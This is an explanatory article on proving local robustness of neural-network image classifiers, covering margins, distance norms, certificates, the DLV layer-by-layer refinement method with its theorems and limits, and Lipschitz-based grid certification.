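# Proving Local Robustness of Classifiers by Discretising and Refining the Input Region

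## What does it mean to prove that a label is stable near an input?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed set, such as one of ten labels for a picture of a handwritten digit. It is locally robust at a particular input if every input in a stated region around that one gets the same label. Engineers also call this property stability, the term used in ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on proving such properties.

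Researchers study this property because trained classifiers often lack it. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the concern to two groups who independently found that a small, deliberate change to an input could flip its label. For images, the change can be too slight for a person to see. One family of methods tries to prove that no input in a region around a given input has a different label. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so these methods replace it with finitely many points or cells, check those, and refine wherever the check is inconclusive.

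### The classifier as a function

Most of this work concerns neural networks. A network is a function that takes a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel) and returns one score per class. The label is the class with the highest score. The network computes these scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous one by fixed weights, adds constants, and usually passes the results through an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(u, 0), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the input (0, 1) produces the values 1, −2 and 1 in the first hidden layer. The ReLU changes these to 1, 0 and 1, and the middle unit, which outputs zero, is called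 inactive.

A network small enough to check by hand is useful for the remaining terms. It takes a single number x and has three hidden units:

- h₁ = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.6)
- h₃ = ReLU(x − 0.7)

Class A scores 1 + 40h₂ and class B scores 20h₁ + 20h₃. At x = 0 every hidden unit is zero, so A scores 1, B scores 0, and the label is A.

That lead, called the margin, is the score of the assigned class minus the highest score of any other class. The label stays the same as long as the margin is positive. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds the subtraction to the network as an extra layer, so proving stability means proving that the original class scores higher than every other class across the region. The exact minimum of the margin is hard to compute, so practical tools compute provable lower bounds instead, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*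 (2026) explains. If the lower bound is above zero, the margin is positive throughout the region.

In the small network, the margin stays at 1 up to x = 0.5, drops to −1 at x = 0.6, and returns to 1 at x = 0.7, where it stays. The label is B between x = 0.55 and x = 0.65.

### Which inputs count as near

The region is usually the set of all inputs within some distance of the original, and most of the literature uses one of three distances. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 equal steps, as in an ordinary greyscale image after scaling. The table gives the size of two changes under each distance. The first change moves two pixels by 0.3 and 0.4, and the second moves all 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 image by one step.

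| Distance | What it measures | Two pixels, by 0.3 and 0.4 | 784 pixels, by 1/255 each | Region for two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Sum of the changes | 0.7 | 3.07 | Diamond |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 0.11 | Disc |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.4 | 0.004 | Square |

A radius therefore means little without its distance measure. With a radius of 0.5, the two-pixel change falls inside the L2 and L∞ regions but outside the L1 region. Most verification work uses L∞, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025). The region need not be a ball. ISO/IEC gives the example of all rotations of a car photograph by up to 5 degrees.

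The person posing the question chooses the size of the region, assuming that every input inside it deserves the same label. This assumption is often easy to accept for small radii. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the L∞ distance from each test image in MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits, to its nearest neighbour. The closest pair was 0.33 apart, much further than the radii verifiers typically examine.

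An input inside the region is an adversarial example if the classifier labels it differently from the original. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) show a perturbation of L2 length 0.88 that changes a traffic-sign classifier's label from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight". The 2018 survey also requires that a human would give both images the same label. Nobody can ask a human about every point in a region, so closeness to the original stands in for human judgement.

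The maximum safe radius is the distance from the input to the nearest adversarial example. For the small network at x = 0, it is 0.55. Any adversarial example gives an upper limit on this radius, but a lower limit requires a proof. Wu and colleagues point out that the upper limit may be loose, because a nearer adversarial example may exist.

### Certificates and the programs that produce them

A certificate is a proof that the region contains no adversarial example. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) gives the logical form: a local certificate is a condition whose truth at an input implies robustness there. The implication runs one way only. In the small network the margin never changes by more than 20 per unit of x, so from its value of 1 it cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.05. This certifies every radius below 0.05. It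 leaves the stretch from there to 0.55 unproved, although the label holds there too. (Some authors, Brau and colleagues among them, use "certificate" for the radius itself.)

A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It can prove robustness, find a counterexample, or reach no conclusion, and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes these results as 1, −1 and 0. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a region that contains an adversarial example. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either certifies the region or finds an adversarial example.

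Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns 0 is sound. Completeness is harder because deciding local robustness for ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can always do it in polynomial time. According to Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, complete verifiers take exponential time. Incomplete verifiers run faster by using approximations, but they fail to certify some robust regions, more often as the network gets deeper or the radius larger. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) reports that the verifier Marabou always reaches a verdict on very small networks, with one layer of ten ReLU neurons.

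A complete verifier checks one radius per call, but repeated calls can approximate the maximum safe radius by binary search. The search starts with one radius known to be safe and a larger one known to be unsafe. Each call tests the midpoint, which then replaces the safe radius if it is safe and the unsafe radius if it is not. Ten calls shrink the interval between them by a factor of 1,024.

### One input, many inputs, and the right answer

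A certificate covers the region around one input and doesn't measure how robust a network is on average. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) has separate measures for the two. Pointwise robustness is the smallest radius at which stability fails at a given input. Over the whole distribution of inputs, adversarial frequency describes how often stability fails within a chosen radius, and adversarial severity describes how close to the inputs those failures lie. A network with a low adversarial frequency can still be unstable at a particular input, such as an image of a stop sign.

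Developers commonly verify the region around each image in a test set and report the share that passes. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen consider this useful for comparing networks, but say it gives no guarantee for regions around images outside the set. Even within the set, the share may be known only as a range, because the verifier may not reach a conclusion on every image. For example, if a network mislabels 3 of 100 test images and, of the other 97, a verifier certifies 80, finds adversarial examples for 10 and reaches no conclusion on 7, then between 80 and 87 per cent of the images are both correctly labelled and robust.

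Stability also differs from correctness. If a network is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate shows only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood, as Brau and colleagues stress. A digit classifier that always returns "7" is stable everywhere but wrong about most digits. Definitions of robustness differ on whether the label must be correct. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, require every input in the region to receive the true label, so under their definition a network cannot be robust at an image it gets wrong. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen instead compare each label with the one the network gave the original image. The two definitions agree whenever that original label is correct.

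### Why passing tests do not add up to a proof

A single adversarial example disproves stability, and anyone can check it by running the classifier and seeing the different label. A point that keeps its label is not enough to prove stability, because any untested point could still get a different one.

Testing the small network from earlier at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, over the region from −1 to 1, gives label A each time with a margin of exactly 1. Halving the spacing gives nine points, all with the same result. Yet 5 per cent of the region has label B. Halving the spacing again adds a point at 0.625, which has label B. A tester who stopped at nine points could not have told this network from one whose margin is 1 throughout the region.

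Trained networks do this too. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell points above a curve from points below it. The network had two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, and was more than 99 per cent accurate. They took a square extending 1 unit in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11) and tested the centre and eight surrounding points. All nine had the same label, although the square contained points of the other class.

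Passing many random tests is even weaker evidence of stability when a network has hundreds of inputs instead of two. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial changes are easy to compute for someone searching for them, but rarely turn up by chance unless they are large. An unstable network may therefore pass a great many tests. Random samples can support a claim about how much of the region keeps its label, which is weaker than a claim about all of it.

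### Why not test everything?

Software testing has the same asymmetry. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. According to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, he made an exception in the same essay for functions with finitely many inputs, which can be proved correct by testing every input. This exception seems to cover digital images, because each pixel of an ordinary greyscale image takes one of 256 values, so any region around the image contains finitely many images that a camera could store.

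For some regions, we can prove that a label is stable by running the classifier on every input. Suppose a single pixel of a 28 by 28 image may change to any value. Each of the 784 pixels has 255 alternatives, which gives 199,920 variants, and a computer can run a small network on all of them. If two pixels may change at once, the number rises to about 20 billion, which would take a lot of computation but is conceivable.

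If every pixel can change by one grey level up or down, each of the 784 pixels has up to three options, so the region contains up to 3^784 images, about 10^374. Checking that many at a trillion images per second would take more than 10^354 years. A fully black or fully white pixel can move in only one direction, but even if all 784 pixels were like that, there would be 2^784 images, about 10^236. If each pixel can change by up to 25 grey levels each way, roughly a tenth of the brightness scale, the region contains up to about 10^1339 images. In 2016, Huang and colleagues called searching a region in unit steps "exhaustive, albeit impractical".

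Many verification problems instead treat brightness as a real number. The region then contains infinitely many points, and any finite list of tests covers a negligible fraction of them.

A method that proves stability over such a region has to rule out a label change between the points it tests, and it has to avoid testing most of the points in the region. The first requirement matters even for stored images, which have no values between one grey level and the next, because the obvious way to test fewer points is to skip grey levels, and this leaves real images untested in the gaps.

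## How did the first method refine a discretised region layer by layer?

Huang and colleagues addressed both requirements in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, the 2016 paper with the nine-point example. They published a longer version in 2017 at Computer Aided Verification, a conference on proving programs correct. They handled the gaps between tested points by defining a kind of step that cannot skip over a label change. They kept the number of tests down by moving the search into the network's hidden layers and changing only some of the values there. Their program, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), searches for an adversarial example near a given input and reports the network safe at that input if it finds none.

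Earlier verifiers had handled only tiny networks. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) trace the idea of proving that a label stays constant over a neighbourhood to a system by Pulina and Tacchella. That system ran on networks with one hidden layer and fewer than a dozen hidden units. Reluplex, a verifier that appeared shortly after the first version of DLV, translates a whole ReLU network into constraints. Its developers demonstrated it on networks with 300 ReLU units, while Huang and colleagues counted 630,016 ReLU units in their network for handwritten digits. A submission to the UK's 2021 research assessment credits Huang and colleagues with starting the study of safety verification for modern deep networks.

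### Regions inside the network

At each layer, an input x produces a list of numbers, one per unit, called the input's activation in that layer. In layer 0, the input layer, the activation is the list of pixel values. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so it can have a region around it, as an image can.

Huang and colleagues write ηₖ for the region in layer k, and N, ηₖ ⊨ x for the claim that the network N gives every activation in ηₖ the same label as x after the remaining layers process it. For k = 0, this claim is local robustness. In a hidden layer, it is hard to judge whether everything in the region should have the same label, because the values are not pixel brightnesses. Huang and colleagues used deeper layers because of a widely held view that each layer separates the classes a little more, until a flat boundary can divide them.

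### Steps that cannot hide a label change

A manipulation moves an activation to another point in the same layer by changing some or all of its values. Manipulations are meant to model changes such as scratches, bad weather or a different camera angle. DLV uses simpler ones, which raise or lower the value of each unit in a chosen set by a fixed step, or leave it unchanged. Two units allow eight manipulations, and d units allow 3^d − 1.

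Each manipulation spans a box containing every point whose values lie between those of its start and end. With two units, a diagonal move spans a rectangle, while a horizontal one spans only a line segment. A set of manipulations is valid if the starting point lies strictly inside the area their boxes cover together. Four diagonal moves, one into each quadrant, meet this condition. A single diagonal move is not enough because the starting point is a corner of its box.

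DLV checks labels only at the ends of a manipulation, so it could miss a label change inside the box. A manipulation is minimal if it cannot be split into two smaller ones that meet at a point whose label differs from those at both ends. Any label change in the box of a minimal manipulation therefore shows up at one of the ends.

In the three-unit network from the previous section, which assigns label B only between 0.55 and 0.65, a move from 0.5 to 0.625 is minimal because its ends have labels A and B, and every point between them has one of those two labels. A move from 0.5 to 0.75 is not minimal because both ends have label A, but 0.6, which lies between them, has label B.

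### Ladders

A region is usually wider than one step, so the search applies manipulations repeatedly. This produces a ladder, a sequence of activations that starts at the original one and moves from each activation to the next by a valid manipulation. The ladder ends when the next step would leave the region. In the three-unit network, with steps of 0.25 and a region from −1 to 1 around x = 0, the ladder to the right is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.

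Huang and colleagues require two things of a set of ladders:

- It is complete if, at every point on every ladder, each available manipulation continues some ladder in the set. The ladders then form a tree with no branch missing.
- It is covering if the boxes of the manipulations along the ladders together cover the whole region.

The method then counts the label changes between neighbouring points on each ladder. The largest count over all the ladders is the total variation of the region, and the region is a 0-variation if this total is zero. If Δₖ is the set of manipulations in layer k, then N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x means that the region is a 0-variation for a complete and covering set of ladders, that is, the network is safe with respect to these manipulations.

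With moves of 0.25, the three-unit network passes this check. Its two ladders, one to the left and one to the right, are complete and covering, and they contain only the nine points all labelled A in the earlier test. With moves of 0.125, the ladder to the right also contains 0.625, where the label changes from A to B. The label changes back to A at 0.75, so the total variation is 2 and the check fails. Proving robustness therefore requires minimal manipulations as well as boxes that cover the region.

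### The three theorems

The theorems connect three claims: that the label holds throughout a region, that it holds at the points on the ladders, and that it holds at the points on the previous layer's ladders.

| Theorem | Implication | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N, ηₖ ⊨ x ⇒ N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x | None |
| 2 | N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x ⇒ N, ηₖ ⊨ x | The manipulations in Δₖ are minimal |
| 3 | N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x ⇒ N, ηₖ₋₁, Δₖ₋₁ ⊨ x | Δₖ refines Δₖ₋₁ |

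By Theorem 1, if every activation in the region has the same label, then so do the finitely many activations checked on the ladders. A single label change on a ladder therefore disproves safety for that region.

Proving robustness requires Theorem 2, by which a network that passes the finite check is robust over the whole region. The theorem holds because the boxes cover the region and, if a manipulation is minimal, its box cannot contain a label change that the check misses. If a network passes the check but its region contains an adversarial example, at least one manipulation was not minimal.

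Theorem 3 shows that if Δₖ refines Δₖ₋₁, passing the finite check in layer k guarantees passing the one in layer k − 1. Δₖ refines Δₖ₋₁ if, for every move in layer k − 1, a chain of moves in layer k connects the same two endpoints after the network maps them there. If no move in the chain changes the label, the original move doesn't change it either. Passing the check in layer k − 1 doesn't guarantee passing the one in layer k, because the chain may stop at points that the single move skipped.

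A further implication, N, ηₖ ⊨ x ⇒ N, ηₖ₋₁ ⊨ x, connects whole regions. It holds if the deeper region, mapped back one layer, contains the shallower region. Minimal manipulations in a single layer k are then enough to prove robustness at the input. Theorem 2 gives safety for the region in that layer, and applying the implication repeatedly carries it back to layer 0. This proof does not use Theorem 3, which cannot replace Theorem 2 because it leads from one finite check to another.

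### Algorithm 1

The user supplies a network, an input and a starting layer, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Choose a region around the input's activation in the current layer. After the starting layer, this region must cover the previous one when mapped back.
2. Choose the manipulations. After the starting layer, they must refine the previous ones.
3. Search the ladders for a label change.
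4. If there is one, report an adversarial example and stop. Otherwise report the network safe with respect to this region and these manipulations, and go on to the next layer.

The algorithm ends when it finds a label change or has checked the output layer.

DLV can choose the region automatically. In the starting layer, it selects the units whose values are furthest from the layer's average, up to a number that the user sets. Huang and colleagues reasoned that extreme values carry the most explicit information, so changing them is more likely to flip the label. They also tried selecting units by derivatives, which worked less well in their experiments. Each selected value may rise or fall by a set number of steps, and the other values in the layer stay fixed.

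For each unit it has already selected, DLV picks the one with the most extreme value among the next-layer units that depend on it. It then enlarges the region around these new units until the region, mapped back to the previous layer, covers the old one.

Choosing the manipulations is harder because the definition of refinement requires a chain of new moves to end exactly where the old move ends. When Huang and colleagues enforced this, the steps became so small that the search took an unacceptable amount of computation. They instead used refinement up to a precision ε, which only requires the old endpoint to lie inside the box of the chain's last move and the ends of that move to be at most ε apart.

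DLV uses Z3, an existing satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which takes a formula about numbers and either finds values that make it true or shows that none exist. Z3 checks that a new region covers the old one and that the new manipulations refine the old ones. These conditions have the form "for every activation and every move there is a chain such that …". DLV also uses Z3 to search for label changes within a layer and to translate hidden activations back into inputs. DLV never gives Z3 a single formula for the whole network, so it can run on networks far larger than those Reluplex had handled.

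DLV translates each hidden activation it visits back into an input so that it can find the activation's label. It works backwards one layer at a time, keeping the result at each layer within that layer's region, until it has an input that produces the activation. It then runs the network on that input. Several inputs may produce the same hidden activation, because a ReLU turns every negative number into zero, but they all get the same label, so DLV can use any of them. If no input produces the activation, DLV discards it.

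If 150 units are selected and each can be raised, lowered or left alone, there are about 4 × 10^71 combinations. DLV therefore splits the selected units into small groups called features, which it treats as independent. In the image experiments, a feature had five units and hence 242 possible moves. The 150 units would form 30 such features, with 7,260 moves in total if DLV searches each feature separately.

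DLV can take the features in a fixed order, which Huang and colleagues call single-path search, or try many orders, which they call multi-path search. Multi-path search takes longer but may find adversarial examples closer to the original image.

### Two dimensions, worked through

In the nine-point example, DLV starts in the input layer, where the region η₀ is the square extending 1 unit each way from (3.59, 1.11). The eight moves lead to the corners of the square and the midpoints of its sides. The four diagonal moves span four unit squares, which together fill η₀.

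All nine points have the same label, so N, η₀, Δ₀ ⊨ x holds. However, N, η₀ ⊨ x is false because the square also contains points of the other class. By Theorem 2, the moves in Δ₀ cannot all be minimal. Stopping here would give a "safe" verdict for a region that contains adversarial examples.

DLV then moves to the first hidden layer and selects units 17 and 19 of its 20 units. It lets unit 17's value vary by 3.6 in each direction and unit 19's by 3.52, which is enough for the new region to cover the square when mapped back. The precision ε is 0.1. The new manipulations refine the old ones, and when DLV maps the resulting activations back to the input layer, they form a finer set of points than the original nine. One of these points has the other label, so N, η₁, Δ₁ ⊨ x fails and DLV reports an adversarial example.

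The two results are consistent. Theorem 3 guarantees that a network that passes in the hidden layer also passes in the input layer, but a pass in the input layer guarantees nothing about the hidden one. Refinement corrected a wrong verdict in this case, but the example ends in a counterexample, so it doesn't show DLV proving any region robust.

### Results on image classifiers

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on networks for four image collections, using a laptop with a 2.7 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory. The collections were MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The ImageNet classifier was VGG16, a network with about 138 million parameters that another group had entered in a 2014 competition.

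| Images | Starting layer | Units DLV could change | Time to find an adversarial example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | Up to 150 of 21,632 | Up to several minutes | Label change for most images within 100 units; "safe" verdicts with a limit of 40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | Up to 500 | Seconds to 20 minutes | Adversarial examples for 16 images shown |
| GTSRB | 1 | Up to 1,000 | Seconds to about 20 minutes | Stop sign and others changed |
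| ImageNet | 2 | Up to 20,000 of 3,211,264 | Not stated | One street sign unsafe, another "safe" |

In each of these runs, the step was 1.0 and each selected value could move by at most one step, so DLV tried three settings per unit.

The MNIST network had about 600,000 parameters in 12 layers and was more than 99 per cent accurate. Some of its labels changed after DLV had altered fewer than 30 values in the first hidden layer. In other runs, with a limit of 40 values, DLV searched every layer through to the output, found no label change, and reported the network safe at each layer. This is the most complete verification result in the paper because the algorithm ran to the end.

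DLV found adversarial examples for many more images when the limit on the number of units was higher. In a separate test on 500 randomly chosen MNIST images, it followed a single path and took one to two minutes per image. It found adversarial examples for 52.3 per cent of the images with a limit of 75 units, 79 per cent with 150, and 98 per cent with 450. A higher limit means a larger region, so the successes at higher limits do not contradict the failures at lower ones, but they show that a search over 75 units is weak evidence about what happens when more units change.

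A CIFAR-10 example shows the same effect on one image. DLV raised the limit from 25 to 145 units in steps of 20. The network's label stayed the same until the last step, when it changed to truck.

For traffic signs, Huang and colleagues used multi-path search. DLV took about 20 minutes to alter a stop sign, which the network had recognised with a confidence of 1.0, so that the network labelled it a 30 speed limit with a confidence of 0.79. It took seconds to alter an 80 speed limit sign so that the network labelled it a 30 speed limit with a confidence of 0.99.

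On ImageNet, DLV changed 6,346 values in the second layer, 0.2 per cent of the total, and the network then classified a street sign as a bird house. DLV reported another street sign as safe after finding no label change with a limit of 20,000 values, which is only about 0.6 per cent of the layer.

### Does a "safe" verdict prove anything?

Huang and colleagues claim that DLV is guaranteed to find an adversarial example if one exists "for the given region and family of manipulations". The theorems support this claim if the manipulations are minimal and the search is exhaustive, but the runs on image classifiers did not establish that either condition held.

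The deeper problem is showing that a move is minimal. A move between two points with the same label is minimal only if no smaller move can stop inside its box at a point with another label. If every point in the box is a possible stop, checking this means proving that the network is robust throughout the box, which is the original problem on a smaller region. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a set of manipulations is minimal is intractable for a deep network. They argue that refinement partly makes up for this, because the steps get finer from layer to layer and, for discrete data, cannot get finer than one unit.

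For stored images, this argument works in the input layer because a step of one grey level is automatically minimal, but it requires an impractical search through every image in the region. The image runs avoided that search by starting in hidden layers, where the argument does not justify a step of 1.0. Hidden values are real numbers, so a step of 1.0 may pass over activations that real images produce and that the network labels differently.

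The precision ε creates another gap. The proof of Theorem 3 needs the chain of deeper moves to end exactly at the old endpoint, but under the relaxed rule that endpoint may lie inside the box of the last move, where DLV has not checked the label. Inferring that the endpoint keeps its label would require knowing that the last move is minimal. In the image runs, ε was 1.0, as large as the step in the starting layer.

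The method also assumes that features are independent. Suppose the margin is 1.5 and changing either of two features lowers it by 1. Each change alone leaves a margin of 0.5, but both together bring it to −0.5 and flip the label. A program that tested the features separately would miss this. DLV changes features in sequence, so it can reach some combinations, but a single path reaches only a few of them. Multi-path search uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples the possible paths and spends more time on promising ones. It is guaranteed to converge only with infinitely many samples, so stopping after 20 minutes without finding an adversarial example does not rule out one on the remaining paths.

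Finally, DLV holds the unselected units fixed. Goodfellow and Papernot's main objection was that DLV could therefore miss an adversarial example that changes a unit assumed to be irrelevant, so the method gives no absolute guarantee. The restriction also makes it hard to say which images a verdict covers. In a convolutional layer, the usual first layer of an image classifier, each pixel feeds many units, so a small change to an image usually alters many hidden values. A region in which only 40 of 21,632 values can change may leave out most of the images near the original. When the search starts in layer 1 without a region in the input layer, it is not guaranteed to cover any particular distance from the image.

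A "safe" verdict from one of these runs therefore covers only the combinations of steps DLV tried, on the units it selected. The verdict is evidence from a systematic search, but it does not certify that all images within a stated distance are safe. This limitation does not apply to the adversarial examples.

Researchers have used "sound" and "complete" differently when describing this method. Huang and colleagues describe their layer-by-layer analysis as sound, and as complete when the manipulations are minimal. By "complete" they mean that the search finds every adversarial example, a property more commonly called soundness. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, follow the common usage and classify the original DLV as complete but possibly unsound, since its soundness depends on minimality. The version they wrote for their survey is sound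 but incomplete. DLV was the only method they reviewed that searched in the hidden layers.

### How far it scaled

DLV ran on VGG16 at a time when other verifiers could handle a few hundred hidden units, and Goodfellow and Papernot recognised this as an advance. But comparing network sizes overstates DLV's advantage, because Reluplex was solving a harder problem. Reluplex handled continuous regions directly and its search was complete, whereas DLV searched under 1 per cent of one layer of VGG16. "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks", the paper that introduced DLV, concluded that verification, as opposed to finding adversarial examples, takes time exponential in the number of features and is prohibitive for larger images. It expressed the hope that running the search in parallel would help.

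Later measurements cover DLV only as a tool for finding adversarial examples. Huang's slides, *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, compare it with DeepGame, a successor that treats the search as a two-player game. The aim was to flip the label by changing as few input values as possible. On average, DLV took 181 seconds per MNIST image and changed 13 values, while DeepGame took 4 seconds and changed 6. On CIFAR-10, DLV took 158 seconds and changed 3.5 values, while DeepGame took 5 seconds and changed 2.9.

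Repeating the original experiments would now take some effort. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues list Python 2.7 and version 1.2.2 of the neural-network library Keras among the requirements on their code page, *DLV (Deep Learning Verification)*, and warn that DLV does not work well with Keras 2.

The 2018 survey by Huang and colleagues also describes the layer-by-layer method as having high complexity. It cites later work that repaired the weakest part of the argument by using a network's Lipschitz constant, when it is known, to guarantee that the manipulations are minimal.

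## What rules out a label change between grid points, and how is a huge grid searched?

DLV's proof depended on minimal manipulations, and checking for them is intractable in a deep network. Wu and colleagues replaced minimality with a condition that a program can test by running the network at each grid point. The condition uses a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. If one class leads by a wide margin at a grid point and the scores change slowly, the same class must lead at every input nearby. If such points are spaced closely enough, the inputs near them make up the whole region.

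### How fast can a score change?

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. Write N(x, c) for the score of class c at input x. The number ħ_c is a Lipschitz constant for class c if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

|N(x′, c) − N(x, c)| ≤ ħ_c · ‖x′ − x‖ₖ

Here ‖x′ − x‖ₖ is the distance between the two inputs, with k = 1, 2 or ∞ for the L1, L2 or L∞ norm. Any number above a valid constant is also valid, so an overestimate is safe, but an underestimate may not be.

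Let g(x) be the margin at x, and let H be the Lipschitz constant of the assigned class's score plus the largest Lipschitz constant of any rival's score. When the input moves a distance r, the assigned class's score falls by at most its constant times r, and each rival's score rises by at most that rival's constant times r. The margin therefore falls by at most H·r, so the label cannot change at any distance less than g(x)/H from x.

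In the three-unit network from the opening section, the scores of classes A and B can each change by up to 40 per unit of x, so H is 80. The margin at x = 0 is 1, so the label cannot change within a distance of 1/80 = 0.0125. The earlier calculation gave 0.05 because it bounded the margin's rate of change directly, at 20 per unit of x. Adding the two constants allows for A's score falling at its maximum rate while B's rises at its maximum rate, which does not happen for any input to this network.

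### From one point to a whole region

Wu and colleagues extend this argument from one point to a grid:

1. Choose a spacing τ. The grid contains every input in the region that differs from the original by a whole number of steps of τ in each coordinate. These points are the corners of small boxes with sides of length τ.
2. Find the longest distance across a box. With n inputs it is d(k,τ) = n^(1/k)·τ, which is nτ for L1, √n·τ for L2 and τ for L∞. A point inside a box is at most ½τ from the nearest corner along each axis, and so at most ½d(k,τ) from it overall. This is the covering radius.
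3. Run the network at every grid point x and check that d(k,τ) ≤ 2g(x)/H. In other words, the margin must be at least as large as the most it could lose over the covering radius.
4. If every grid point passes, no label change can occur within the covering radius of any of them.

If all the grid points also have the original label, the region contains no adversarial example. Otherwise, the grid gives an estimate of the maximum safe radius, M. Let F be the distance from the original input to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. M cannot exceed F, because any larger radius would include that adversarial example.

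Now suppose there were an adversarial example closer than F − ½d(k,τ). Some grid point lies within ½d(k,τ) of it and, by step 4, has the same label. That grid point would be an adversarial example closer than F, which contradicts the choice of F. Therefore

F − ½d(k,τ) ≤ M ≤ F

and the true radius lies at most ½d(k,τ) below the grid's answer.

### Two inputs, then 784

Suppose a network has two inputs, the L∞ region has radius 0.6, and the constants sum to H = 2. Suppose also that the network assigns the original label at every grid point with a margin of at least 0.3. Under L∞, d(k,τ) equals τ, so the condition is τ ≤ 2 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.3.

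With a spacing of 0.3, each input either keeps its original value or changes by −0.6, −0.3, 0.3 or 0.6, so the two inputs give 25 grid points. No point in the region is more than 0.15 from the nearest grid point, and over that distance the margin can fall by at most 0.3. If the margin is at least 0.3 at every grid point, it therefore never becomes negative in the region, and 25 runs of the network are enough to certify it. A margin of exactly 0.3 could reach zero midway between grid points. Wu and colleagues count such a tie as no label change, and margins above 0.3 rule out ties.

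The same spacing over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image gives up to 5^784 (about 10^548) grid points. Wu and colleagues prove that the running time grows polynomially with the ratio of radius to spacing, but exponentially with the number of inputs.

L1 and L2 also require finer spacing as the number of inputs grows. The table keeps the margin at 0.3 and H at 2.

| Distance | Largest spacing, 2 inputs | Largest spacing, 784 inputs |
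|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| L2 | 0.21 | 0.011 |
| L1 | 0.15 | 0.0004 |

The L1 spacing for 784 inputs is about a tenth of one grey level, so that grid would be finer than the grey levels a camera can store. But comparing spacings alone makes L∞ look better than it is, because the same network usually has a larger Lipschitz constant under L∞. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.01 is a move of 0.01 under L∞ and 0.28 under L2, so the resulting change in score per unit of distance is 28 times as large under L∞.

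### Near a label boundary

The condition in step 3 applies to every grid point in the region, and it nearly always fails if the region contains an adversarial example. If two neighbouring grid points have different labels, the point halfway between them is within the covering radius of both. If both grid points passed the condition, this midpoint would need to have both labels, which is possible only if the two classes tie there. Taken literally, the theorem can therefore certify a robust region but can hardly ever estimate M in a region that is not robust.

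The proof works even if the theorem's condition holds only at the grid points closer to the original than F, all of which have the original label. In the three-unit network, with a spacing of 0.0625 and with 20, the limit on the margin itself, in place of H, the condition requires a margin of 20 × 0.03125 = 0.625. Every grid point from 0 to 0.5 has a margin of 1 and passes. The next point, 0.5625, has label B, so F is 0.5625. Its margin is only 0.25, so it fails the condition, but the lower limit on M does not depend on it. The grid therefore proves that M lies between 0.53125 and 0.5625, and the true value is 0.55.

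This example is easy because the margin stays at 1 until just before the boundary. Suppose instead that H is 2, the spacing is 0.3 and the margin shrinks by 0.5 per unit of distance. Grid points within 0.6 of the boundary then have less than the required margin of 0.3, so they fail even though their labels are correct. Halving the spacing halves both the required margin and the width of this band. A fine enough grid can prove any radius smaller than M, because the margin has a positive minimum over such a region, but the number of points needed rises steeply as the radius approaches M.

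### At the edge of the region

Step 3 checks only grid points inside the region. For an L∞ region whose radius is a multiple of τ, these points cover the whole region. L1 and L2 regions have corners or curved edges that cut through the boxes, so the grid point nearest to an input in the region may lie outside it and go unchecked.

An L2 region of radius 1 with two input dimensions and a grid spacing of 1 contains only five grid points: the centre and the four points at distance 1 along the axes. The input (0.707, 0.707) is on the edge of the region and 0.77 from the nearest of these points, which is more than the covering radius of 0.71. The grid point (1, 1) would cover it but lies outside the region. Wu and colleagues miss this case in their covering lemma because their proof treats every corner of a box as if it were inside the region.

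L1 regions can fail in the same way when the radius is not a multiple of the spacing. In three dimensions, with a spacing of 1 and a radius of 1.98, the input (0.66, 0.66, 0.66) is 1.66 from the nearest grid point inside the region, which is more than the covering radius of 1.5. In both cases, adding the grid points that lie outside the region but within the covering radius of it ensures that every input in the region is within the covering radius of a grid point.

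### Where the constants come from

Wu and colleagues assume that valid constants are available. The simplest way to get a valid constant for the whole network is to multiply the constants of its layers. As Brau and colleagues explain, the L2 constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1 because it never moves two numbers further apart.

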